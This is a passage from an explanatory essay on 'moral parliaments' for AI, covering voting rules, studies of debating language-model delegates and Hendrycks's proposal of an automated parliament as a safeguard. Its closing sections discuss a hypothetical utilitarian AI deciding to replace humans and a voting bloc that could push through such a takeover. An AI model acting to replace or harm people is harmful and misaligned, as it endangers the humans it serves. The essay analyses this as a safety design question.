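| Value Kaleidoscope, on considerations for and against everyday acts | 15% |
| Moral Machine, on whom a self-driving car should spare | 0.7% |

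A parliament facing decisions like those in the Moral Machine data could replace one rule with the other and change fewer than one decision in a hundred. Its delegates might not think the amendment worth arguing over, unless the few decisions it changed were the important ones.

### Delegates that can talk

Language models can play delegates who argue with one another. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a system in which copies of one model, each with a different persona, discuss a problem for three rounds, write their own answers and vote. The researchers can switch between simple, ranked, approval and cumulative voting, in the last of which each agent has up to 25 points to distribute. The agents have personas rather than moral theories with credences, but the design could presumably accommodate such theories.

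Discussion can change a decision even if the delegates start out identical. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that, for six different models, groups of copies were more approving of breaking moral norms after six rounds of discussion than the model was alone. In principle, a hundred delegates for one moral theory vote as one delegate would. If the delegates are language models, though, a motion to lengthen the debate might change the outcome much as a new voting rule would.

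Other systems let someone adjust the moral method itself. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the user can set the ethical framework of the model that judges a debate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells one model to imagine a negotiation among everyone affected and treat what they would agree on as the moral answer.

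*MET* (2026) comes closest to a system that chooses its own decision rule. For each situation, it prompts a model to select from a list of ways to handle moral uncertainty, such as committing to the most defensible framework, maximising expected value or choosing the least harmful outcome. But the researchers wrote the list, no delegates vote on the selection, and the model can choose differently next time.

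The weight of each theory could also vary with the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2026) point out in *Accounting for Context* that consequentialism assumes an agent can predict the effects of its actions, which it often can't. They show that taking such factors into account can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to prefer one option to another if every theory does.

For example, suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, option A beats option B by 3 units on one theory and loses by 1 on the other. In the second, the two theories' scores are swapped. A beats B on average on both theories. But if each theory has only a tenth of the weight in the situation where it favours A, then A scores 0.6 units below B in both situations. If the delegates voted to let seats vary in this way, the parliament could reject an option they all preferred on average.

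No published experiment appears to have let a parliament of moral theories, whether built from trained networks or language models, change its own weights or voting rule.

### An automated parliament for AI

Some researchers have proposed moral parliaments as a safeguard for powerful AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will tend to favour selfish AI systems, and suggests an automated moral parliament as one way to give them better objectives. *Automated Parliaments* applies the same idea to AI systems that people delegate decisions to.

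Hendrycks warns that such a parliament might not benefit humans. One reason is that the moral theories themselves may be unsafe for people. A powerful utilitarian AI might decide that replacing humans with AIs was the most efficient way to increase pleasure. A Kantian AI would refuse to kill people but might not care whether they flourished. All the safeguards in the paper have flaws, so Hendrycks recommends combining several whose flaws differ.

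The voting rule could determine whether a parliament would prevent that danger. Suppose the bloc of 40 wants to replace humanity and the other 60 delegates are opposed. If the largest party decides, the AI goes ahead. Majority rule prevents it as long as the 60 stay united. Under proportional chances voting, the 40 can keep proposing it until they win, just as bloc B could with its takeover.
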